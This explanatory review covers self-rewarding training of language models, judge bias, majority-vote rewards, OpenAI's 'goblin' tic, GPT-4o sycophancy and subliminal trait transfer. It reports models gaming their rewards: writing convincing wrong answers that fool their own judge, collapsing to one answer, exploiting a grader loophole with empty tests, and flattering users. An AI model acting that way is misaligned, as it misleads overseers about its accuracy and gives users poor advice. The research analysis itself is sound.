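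The grading instructions award up to five points: one each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for usefulness, for clear organisation, and for expert insight. Each round then has five steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The policy writes four replies to each prompt.
3. The same policy grades each reply three times, and the researchers average the scores.
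4. The best and worst replies form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The researchers train the policy on the pairs with DPO, and the updated policy writes and grades the replies in the next round.

Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

| | After human data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
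| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average reply length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model's win rate doubled on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Self-training also made the model a slightly better judge, but most of its improvement as a judge came from human-ranked data. It agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time before it saw the grading examples. The human-ranked data added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. People had written the replies it judged, so these figures don't measure how well it graded its own replies, which had more than doubled in length.

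Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the higher win rate. When the researchers compared replies to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, they also preferred the later models. This makes it less likely that the gain came only from GPT-4's biases as a judge, though people can also be swayed by length. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

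### Length control and rising scores

Under this procedure, replies keep getting longer and nothing directly trains the model to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to fix both problems. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran four rounds. In each round, the model wrote seven replies to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every reply eleven times.

Their length control changes which replies go into a preference pair. Suppose the average scores for one prompt range from 3.8 to 4.8. With a tolerance of 0.4, the researchers treat every reply in the top 40% of that range, from 4.4 upwards, as equally good and choose the shortest as the preferred reply. The rejected reply is the longest one in the bottom 40%, up to 4.2. Training then doesn't reward a longer answer for scoring only slightly higher.

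Length control worked well. After four rounds, replies averaged 2,003 characters, compared with 1,899 for the original model and 2,212 when the researchers turned length control off in the fourth round. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the paper's other innovation.

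That innovation is a third role for the model, the meta-judge, which reads two of the model's own evaluations of the same reply and picks the one it judges more accurate. The winning and losing evaluations form a preference pair that trains the model as a judge. But the meta-judge became more biased with training. When two evaluations gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, the rate at which it chose the evaluation shown first rose from 48% to 88%.

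The judge's average score for the original model's replies to a fixed set of prompts accordingly rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 after two rounds. The replies had not improved, because the same unchanged model wrote them. An equal rise in every score would have been harmless, since DPO uses only the order of the replies. But the scale ends at 5, so good and excellent replies end up with nearly the same score. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it had been told to use whole points.

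Despite the inflated scores, the judge came to agree with GPT-4 more often. On pairs of the original model's replies, excluding ties, agreement rose from 51.8% before the first round to 59.5% after the fourth. Its agreement with human rankings also improved at first, but the improvement did not last. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and only the replies after that.

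### Losses in the third round

A model trained with DPO can grade replies without grading instructions. The derivation of DPO shows that a reply can be scored by the log ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this score to choose the best and worst of 16 replies to each prompt, then trained the model with DPO on the resulting pairs.

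The score strongly favoured longer replies. The preferred replies were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so the researchers subtracted a small penalty per character and adjusted it until the average length difference was close to zero. In one round with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, this shortened the trained model's replies from 2,570 to 2,109 characters and raised its length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the replies to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%, so the penalty needs careful tuning.

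They also mixed in preference pairs from the model's original training, to keep it from drifting too far towards replies it grades highly. This worked best when those pairs made up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for a Llama 3 model. Even with both safeguards, the third round went badly.

| Policy and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO score | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
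| Zephyr, grading instructions | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO score | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, grading instructions | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

With the DPO score, one extra round erased about three quarters of Llama's gain and more than four fifths of Zephyr's. With grading instructions, Llama ended up worse than it started. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round was partly to blame, but did not test this. *Meta-Rewarding* drew a fresh sample of prompts for each round, and its model kept improving for four rounds. This fits their suggestion, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

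The two kinds of self-grading may also contradict each other. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared them within one 7-billion-parameter model during self-rewarding training. The model's answers to grading instructions and its DPO scores disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round, which is the rate expected by chance, so at least one of the two was probably little better than guessing. To fix this, they trained the two to agree whenever one was confident, and used a pair for DPO only if both ranked the same reply higher. They report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate. Requiring agreement should filter out many random errors, but a gap in the model's knowledge can cause both methods to make the same error.

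### Does a judge favour its own text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Preference leakage is the same tendency towards text from a related model, such as one from the same family or one trained on the judge's output. Leakage could have affected Chen and colleagues' experiment, because they started with models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4, and then used a version of GPT-4 to judge the results. It might have raised all the win rates in the table, but it would not explain why they fell in the third round.

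During self-rewarding training, self-preference does not change the ranking of the policy's replies if the judge adds the same bonus, such as half a point, to all of them. Self-preference does harm when the judge compares the model's text with someone else's, or when the bonus is larger for the replies most typical of the model. In the second case, training strengthens the model's existing habits.

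Measurements in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), made for another purpose, allow a rough estimate of self-preference. Two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, judged wrong answers to school mathematics problems without seeing the correct ones. Before any self-training, Qwen accepted 65% of its own wrong answers and 35% of Gemma's, while Gemma accepted 76% of Qwen's and 54% of its own. Both judges accepted more of Qwen's mistakes, so the gap in Qwen's judgements is not clear evidence of strong favouritism. Gemma was also more lenient than Qwen, by 11 percentage points on Qwen's mistakes and about 20 on Gemma's. Without self-preference, those two differences should be about equal, so the gap of 8 or 9 points between them is consistent with a small bias in both models. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of answers came from samples of different sizes.

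### More convincing wrong answers

Training changed the judges' accuracy much more than this. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B learned from its own judgements of its answers to GSM8K problems. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou turned off its longer reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a brief explanation. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged whether they were correct. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. Finally, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 new questions against correct solutions that the model never saw, either when answering or when judging.

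Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have thought the model got nearly everything right.

Training made the model's wrong answers more likely to pass the judge. Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training, and it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The new wrong answers were tidy and slightly shorter, but contained arithmetic errors. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and left everything else the same. The gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The problem therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO itself.

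This kind of reward hacking does not happen every time. When Gemma-3-12B was both the policy and the judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge can overstate accuracy. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers. Subtracting the true accuracy *a* gives the gap:

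$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

In one run, *f* reached 0.906 and *m* was about 0.035 after training. With *a* at 0.20, the gap is 0.8 × 0.906 − 0.2 × 0.035, or about 0.72.

The bound is simple arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers. How close training came to the limit is more useful to know. Starting from an accuracy of 0.209, the gap could not exceed 0.791 unless accuracy fell, and it reached 0.735. When the model could reason at length on a variant of the test, its accuracy started at 0.836, and the gap reached 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy started at 0.893 and the judge slightly understated it. The headline gap of 0.735 comes from a task that Zhou had made artificially hard. The risk is greatest on tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the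 tasks where a developer would most like it to improve.

### Why three judges hardly helped

Judges from different companies can all accept the same wrong answer. Zhou tested a panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B that accepted an answer only if all three models did. After self-play, in which the policy trained on its own judged answers, the panel still accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs.

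In the run where the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers (581 of about 1,050), Qwen accepted 91% of them, Gemma 92% and Llama 57%. Llama alone therefore did almost as well as the whole panel, which accepted an answer only when all three judges did. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568, or 47%, of the wrong answers. Most of the failure came from how often each judge was wrong by itself, and shared mistakes added another 8 points.

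Zhou explains the shared mistakes with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel where an extra vote in favour never turns an acceptance into a rejection, as in majority or unanimous voting. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore makes them more likely to pass every such panel. The argument would not apply to a judge that uses a different kind of evidence, such as a program that runs the policy's code and checks the result.

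When trained directly against the panel, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. A larger Qwen judge outside the panel accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

### Answering before grading

More careful instructions helped only a little. The ordinary judge accepted about 90% of the wrong answers after self-play, and it still accepted 71.9% when Zhou told it to recompute each answer and reject anything doubtful. The judge accepted just 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison and could accept only an answer that matched, even though it could see the policy's answer in both cases.

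The probable explanation is that the policy's answer influenced the judge's calculation, an effect Zhou calls anchoring. If a judge works out its own answer independently, it will accept a wrong answer only when it makes exactly the same mistake. This cannot happen more often than it makes mistakes at all:

$$f \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

Here the judge's own accuracy is measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it was allowed to work them out, so an independent judge should accept at most about 7% of the wrong answers. The judge told to recompute each answer accepted ten times as many, so it cannot have been checking them independently.

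A higher token limit may also have contributed to the benefit. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved each problem first had 2,048 tokens and could use its longer reasoning, while the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict. Zhou describes the two judges as differing only in whether they commit to an answer first. Giving both the same limit would show more clearly how much of the benefit comes from committing first.

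The remedy also stopped the false progress during training. Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and over three runs the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy still hardly changed.

Committing first also needs a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested judges on programming problems, without any training, by having them choose among 16 candidate programs for each problem and comparing their verdicts with the results of hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap between verdicts and test results from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which usually got its own solution wrong.

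### Rewarding the majority answer

Another approach uses no judge. If a model attempts a problem many times, its most common answer is correct more often than a single attempt, so a developer can reward each attempt that gives that answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. The model attempted each problem 32 times and received a reward of 1 for each attempt that matched the most common answer and 0 for the rest.

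At first this worked well. On two of three sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, the DAPO set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

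This strategy maximized the reward. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward even on questions it has never seen, while a model that tries to solve hard problems sometimes disagrees with itself and loses reward. The reward favored correct answers only when the model agreed on them, which it often did at the beginning of training.

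Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the peak, which they could identify with a small set of problems with known answers. They could train on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how often the model agreed with itself. Or they could label the problems with the original model's majority answers before training and keep those labels fixed. Fixed labels remove the incentive to give the same answer to every problem, because that answer would match few of them. Training on fixed labels achieved about the same accuracy as updating them throughout, so the updates added instability for little benefit.

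In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose two methods that keep the labels changing but make them harder to manipulate. The first rephrases each question and uses the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. The second takes the labels from a teacher model whose weights slowly follow those of the policy. Both trained stably in their experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first method reached 93.7% on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting, though it did slightly worse on a set of harder competition problems.

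With either method, a policy can still be rewarded for giving the same answer to every question. It will give that answer to the rewritten question too, and the slow teacher will eventually copy it. Both methods make this strategy harder to reach during training, which may be enough in practice, but they protect against it less reliably than fixed labels do.

Majority voting also depends heavily on what the model already knows. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Of the original models, only those specialised in mathematics improved, except for a general Qwen model that at first improved at science but collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. Rewarding a model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting. A small Llama model learned from majority votes after the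 researchers had trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and it improved more if they had first trained it on a large amount of mathematical text.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic account. They prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model and reaches a stable state. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they show that the chance of failure on a random prompt after *T* rounds is at most

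$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples per round. κ<sub>0</sub> is large if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many replies, but the effect of κ<sub>0</sub> shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because *q* is below 1. *c* is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most probable reply, across all prompts and rounds, and γ measures how much more probable that reply is than the second most probable one.

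The result depends on an unusual definition of success. The model succeeds on a prompt if it gives its own most likely reply a probability above 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the developer chooses. The reply does not have to be correct, and nobody has to prefer it, so a model that always answered with the same sentence would succeed on every prompt.

The reward also differs from the one Yuan and colleagues used. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to the reply, so the model never evaluates anything. Training under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 then squares the probability of every reply and rescales the results. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the odds of the wrong answer grow from 1.5 to 2.25 after one round and to about 26 after three. The model is then 96% certain of a wrong answer, and further rounds bring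 it closer to meeting the theorem's definition of success. The theorem assumes a much smaller penalty, which makes this happen even faster.

The assumption about *c* is also hard to satisfy for ordinary replies. If every token in the favourite reply has a 90% chance, which is a high estimate for conversation, a whole reply of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or about 7 in 10 billion. With *c* that small, the bound is not useful until *n* exceeds roughly a billion examples per round. The assumption is far more realistic for short answers with a clear favourite.

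Fu and colleagues prove that this kind of training makes a model confident and consistent. This can improve accuracy when the answer the model gives most often is usually right, which may be why majority voting works at first for models that are already good at mathematics. They do not show that self-rewarding improves a model's judgement, or that a policy trained this way will avoid reward hacking.

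### Advice and conversation

The majority-vote results and Zhou's self-play results come mainly from mathematics, with some science questions, puzzles and programming. In these subjects, researchers can measure exactly how far a judge's verdicts are from the truth. The self-rewarding, *Meta-Rewarding* and DPO-score experiments used general requests, which are closer to what people ask an assistant. But other language models judged most of the results, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was real. All of these experiments trained on single replies instead of whole conversations.

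The commit-first remedy is hard to apply to conversation because it needs an answer that the judge can match exactly. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job in another city. The judge might commit to "yes, take it", while the policy replies with a question about what the user's partner thinks of moving. The policy's reply could well be better. If the judge rejects every reply that differs from its own, the policy learns to copy the judge's answers. If the developer instead has the judge decide whether the reply is as good as its own, the judge is again rating how good a reply looks.

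Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a list of criteria instead, but leaves this for future work. For the job question, the judge could decide before reading the reply that a good one should ask about family and compare living costs. This might reduce anchoring, but the judge would still have to decide whether the reply did these things well. A policy could also learn to mention every likely item without giving useful advice. Committing first is easier for parts of a conversation that have a definite answer, such as the amount of a refund or the maximum dose of a medicine.

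## How does a small error in the reward become a habit of later models?

A bias in the reward can outlast the reward, because the replies it encourages may become training data for later models. The best-documented case in a commercial product is ChatGPT's habit of using the word "goblin". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the habit developed over several versions of the underlying models.

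### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common, but neither increase looked alarming at the time.

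The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source of most of it. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which was set partly by a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation begins. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per reply as other responses.

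The prompt encourages whimsy, which partly explains this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with these words. OpenAI does not say how much higher, but even a slight advantage could have been enough to create the habit, as with other reward biases.

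### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only to replies with the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions of goblins were in replies without it. The company tracked replies with and without the prompt during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in both.

Suppose that 2.5% of replies use the Nerdy personality, and that 8% of those replies and 0.1% of all others mention a goblin. In a million replies, 2,000 Nerdy replies and 975 others would mention one. If training triples both rates, those counts rise to 6,000 and 2,925. The Nerdy personality still accounts for about two thirds of the total, as it did in ChatGPT, but users who never chose it now see goblins mentioned three times as often.

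OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. This is the most likely explanation, but the company showed only that the two rates rose together. Another reward that slightly favoured creature words everywhere could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, show that reinforcement learning can spread a behaviour in this way. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, always with a system prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The grader had a loophole because it gave full marks to any program whose own test function ran without an error, even if the function tested nothing. Before training, the model never gave a wrong solution and used the loophole. After training, it did so in 50% of its replies under the programmer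 prompt, 42% with no system prompt, and 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

How far a habit spreads can depend on the system prompt used in training. In another experiment, the researchers used SFT to teach models to mention goblins under various system prompts. When they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39% under others. When they used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under others. They suggest that a bland prompt puts the model in nearly the same internal state as no prompt, so training under it changes behaviour that all prompts share.

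This seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but the result also depends on what the model has already learned. The researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the training under a different prompt. They tried three such prompts, and on average the second stage raised the goblin rate outside the prompt used in that stage from 46% to 68%. Without the first stage, that rate was only 0.4% after the same training. If ordinary ChatGPT replies already mentioned goblins occasionally, later personality training could have spread the habit more easily.

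Zhao and colleagues also tested a safeguard. While training the model under one prompt, they added a KL penalty for changing its replies when there was no system prompt. With Qwen3-4B and the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, and the model still mentioned goblins where it was supposed to. Mixing in the original model's replies worked equally well. In the programming experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated use of the loophole under every prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44%, compared with 45% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 38% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated use of the loophole, but accuracy was only 41%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the advantage over an ordinary penalty is uncertain.

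### Into the next model's training data

Developers often reuse replies from reinforcement learning as examples for SFT. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

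| Step | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| From the reward to Nerdy replies | Higher scores for creature words in 76.2% of datasets | The reward made these words more common |
| From Nerdy replies to all replies | Nearly equal proportional increases with and without the prompt | The habit transferred during reinforcement learning |
| From replies to the next model | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | Training on reused replies reinforced the habit |

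The last inference has the least support. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so its own reinforcement learning may have included the faulty reward. OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, a test that would have distinguished the two explanations.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a model's replies strengthens a habit. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone. In each round of SFT, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its predecessor's replies. The traits usually faded or stayed about the same. The few increases were fragile. One trait grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it but nearly vanished when they started with 26.

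With DPO, by contrast, traits often grew round after round, in some runs to an extreme. The researchers always marked the latest model's replies as better than the original model's, and continued training from the latest model. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented the growth.

On this evidence, copying goblin replies into SFT data would probably preserve the habit without making it more common. It would become more common only if training also favoured those replies, for example through the Nerdy reward or preference pairs that rank the newer model's replies higher. OpenAI says that such a tic can also spread when model outputs are reused in preference data.

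### What the remedies could fix

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from future training and filtered out data containing those words. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so these changes could not fix it. Removing a reward does not reverse the changes it has already made to a model's weights, or delete the replies that the model has already written for its successor's training. To fix GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to filter the data and repeat the affected part of the training.

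Removing the reward is still the most important remedy, because otherwise each new model would learn the habit again. But a developer first has to identify which reward caused the habit, and OpenAI did so only after launching GPT-5.4.

Filtering the data removes the visible examples if the developer knows which words to look for. A broad filter would also discard good answers about subjects such as pigeon racing, while a narrow one would miss a new habit, such as mentioning badgers. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained on the filtered data. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any company, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the filter worked.

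For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex system prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and says it makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Such an instruction works immediately and without training, but only when it is in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command to remove it, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

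Instructions may also fail to override what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then instructed it in the system prompt to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26%, while the original model accepted none.

### When users supply the reward

More human feedback might not have prevented the problem. A year before the goblin investigation, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' ratings. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

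In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can do harm in combination. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while each of three new rewards scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If a developer gives one new reward 15% of the total weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.85 − 0.225, or about 0.63 points. If all three new rewards get 15% each, the flattering reply leads by about 0.13. In the real update, some of the other changes concerned memory and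 fresher data, so they may have acted differently.

Before launch, the update scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after the full release. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the mistake to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

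Users' ratings can accurately reflect what people like but still be a poor guide to good advice. Wu and colleagues' review of verbal tics describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated participants made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

The GPT-4o problem was easier to reverse than the goblins because OpenAI noticed it within days and still had the earlier model. A rollback restores the old weights, but it does not remove any of the withdrawn model's replies that are already in a training set. OpenAI does not say whether any were.

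### Traits without visible signs

A word filter can at least find goblins. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's text even though the text shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
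2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the cat prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats much more than it did before, and may add remarks such as "Purrfect!".

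A teacher passes on a trait more easily if the student shares its base, meaning that both models started from the same weights. Suppose that raising one weight makes a model slightly more likely to write both "cat" and the digit 7. A teacher with that weight raised writes a few extra 7s. The student learns to do the same by raising the same weight, which also makes "cat" more likely. In an unrelated model, the weight that produces 7s may have no effect on "cat".

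*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found a larger version of this in real models. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers reversed the student's shift along that direction, more than half of its new preference disappeared.

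The effect occurs in prose as well as in numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference. Checking the meaning of each sentence would not have helped much more than checking for particular words.

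### How much depends on a shared base?

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the model's weights. Even with LoRA, the effect usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the system prompt. In one case, 50% of a student model's answers named wolves under the system prompt from its training, but only 13% did with no system prompt, compared with an original rate of 9%.

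In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a very small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models that did not share a base. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

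Self-generated dialogue usually comes from a model that has the same base as the one being trained. A copy of the policy has the same weights, and a predecessor has the same base unless the developer has since pretrained a new one. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 had the same base as GPT-5.4. The goblin words could spread without a hidden route, because they were visible in the SFT data.

Subliminal learning is a bigger concern when a developer tries to remove a habit. Suppose the developer takes the affected model's replies, deletes every one that mentions a goblin, and uses the rest to train a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from before the habit appeared. The checkpoint and the affected model come from the same base model, so the remaining replies could bring back some of the habit. No one has reported testing this with the goblins.

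Xie and Hu suggested investigating whether such traits survive repeated rounds. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model trained to prefer owls. Each of ten generations started from a fresh copy of the original model and was trained only on number sequences written by the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. That share fell to 56% for the first students and 21% for the tenth generation. These figures may overstate how well traits persist, because the researchers chose two of their three teachers for writing an unusually high share of usable number sequences.

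When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations still moved in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every test question. A developer who tested the models only without the prompt could have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

A judge may pass on a trait even when the student trains only on its own text. In the main experiments of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote made-up words or numbers, and a copy of the same model that preferred a certain animal scored them. The student's preferences shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 valid setups, after a statistical correction for the number of tests. The shifts were small: a mid-sized one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several setups the animals that students named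 did not change. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

### Filtering by source

Provenance filtering can also target a single model's replies. Suppose an SFT set includes 60,000 replies from a model with the goblin habit, and 900 of them contain creature words. A word filter would remove only those 900, while a provenance filter would remove all 60,000, including any that show the habit in ways the developer did not know to look for.

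This requires a record of which checkpoint wrote each reply, under which system prompt, and which reward or judge selected it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends tracking sources and testing the model that generates the data, because inspecting the text is not enough. Vo and colleagues' results suggest running those tests under several system prompts, including the one from training. Detecting a rare tic also takes a large sample.

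Replacing the 60,000 replies may be difficult. An earlier checkpoint could write new ones if it does not have the habit, but it may be less capable. A model with a different base could also write them. Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that it would pass on hidden traits much more weakly, though the student would still copy its visible habits. In either case, the developer has to know when the problem began. OpenAI first saw the goblins clearly in GPT-5.1 but says they may have started earlier.

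## What goes wrong when the user in the conversation is also simulated?

A record of which model wrote each reply covers only the assistant's half of a conversation, but a language model can write the user's half too. Simulated users are cheap, developers can run as many as they like, and no person is harmed if a partly trained assistant treats them badly.

Simulated users also add a source of distribution drift. Each message from the policy or the simulated user becomes part of the context for the next one, so the two speakers can move away from human conversation together. When people write the prompts in advance, the policy can change only its own reply.

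### How small departures compound

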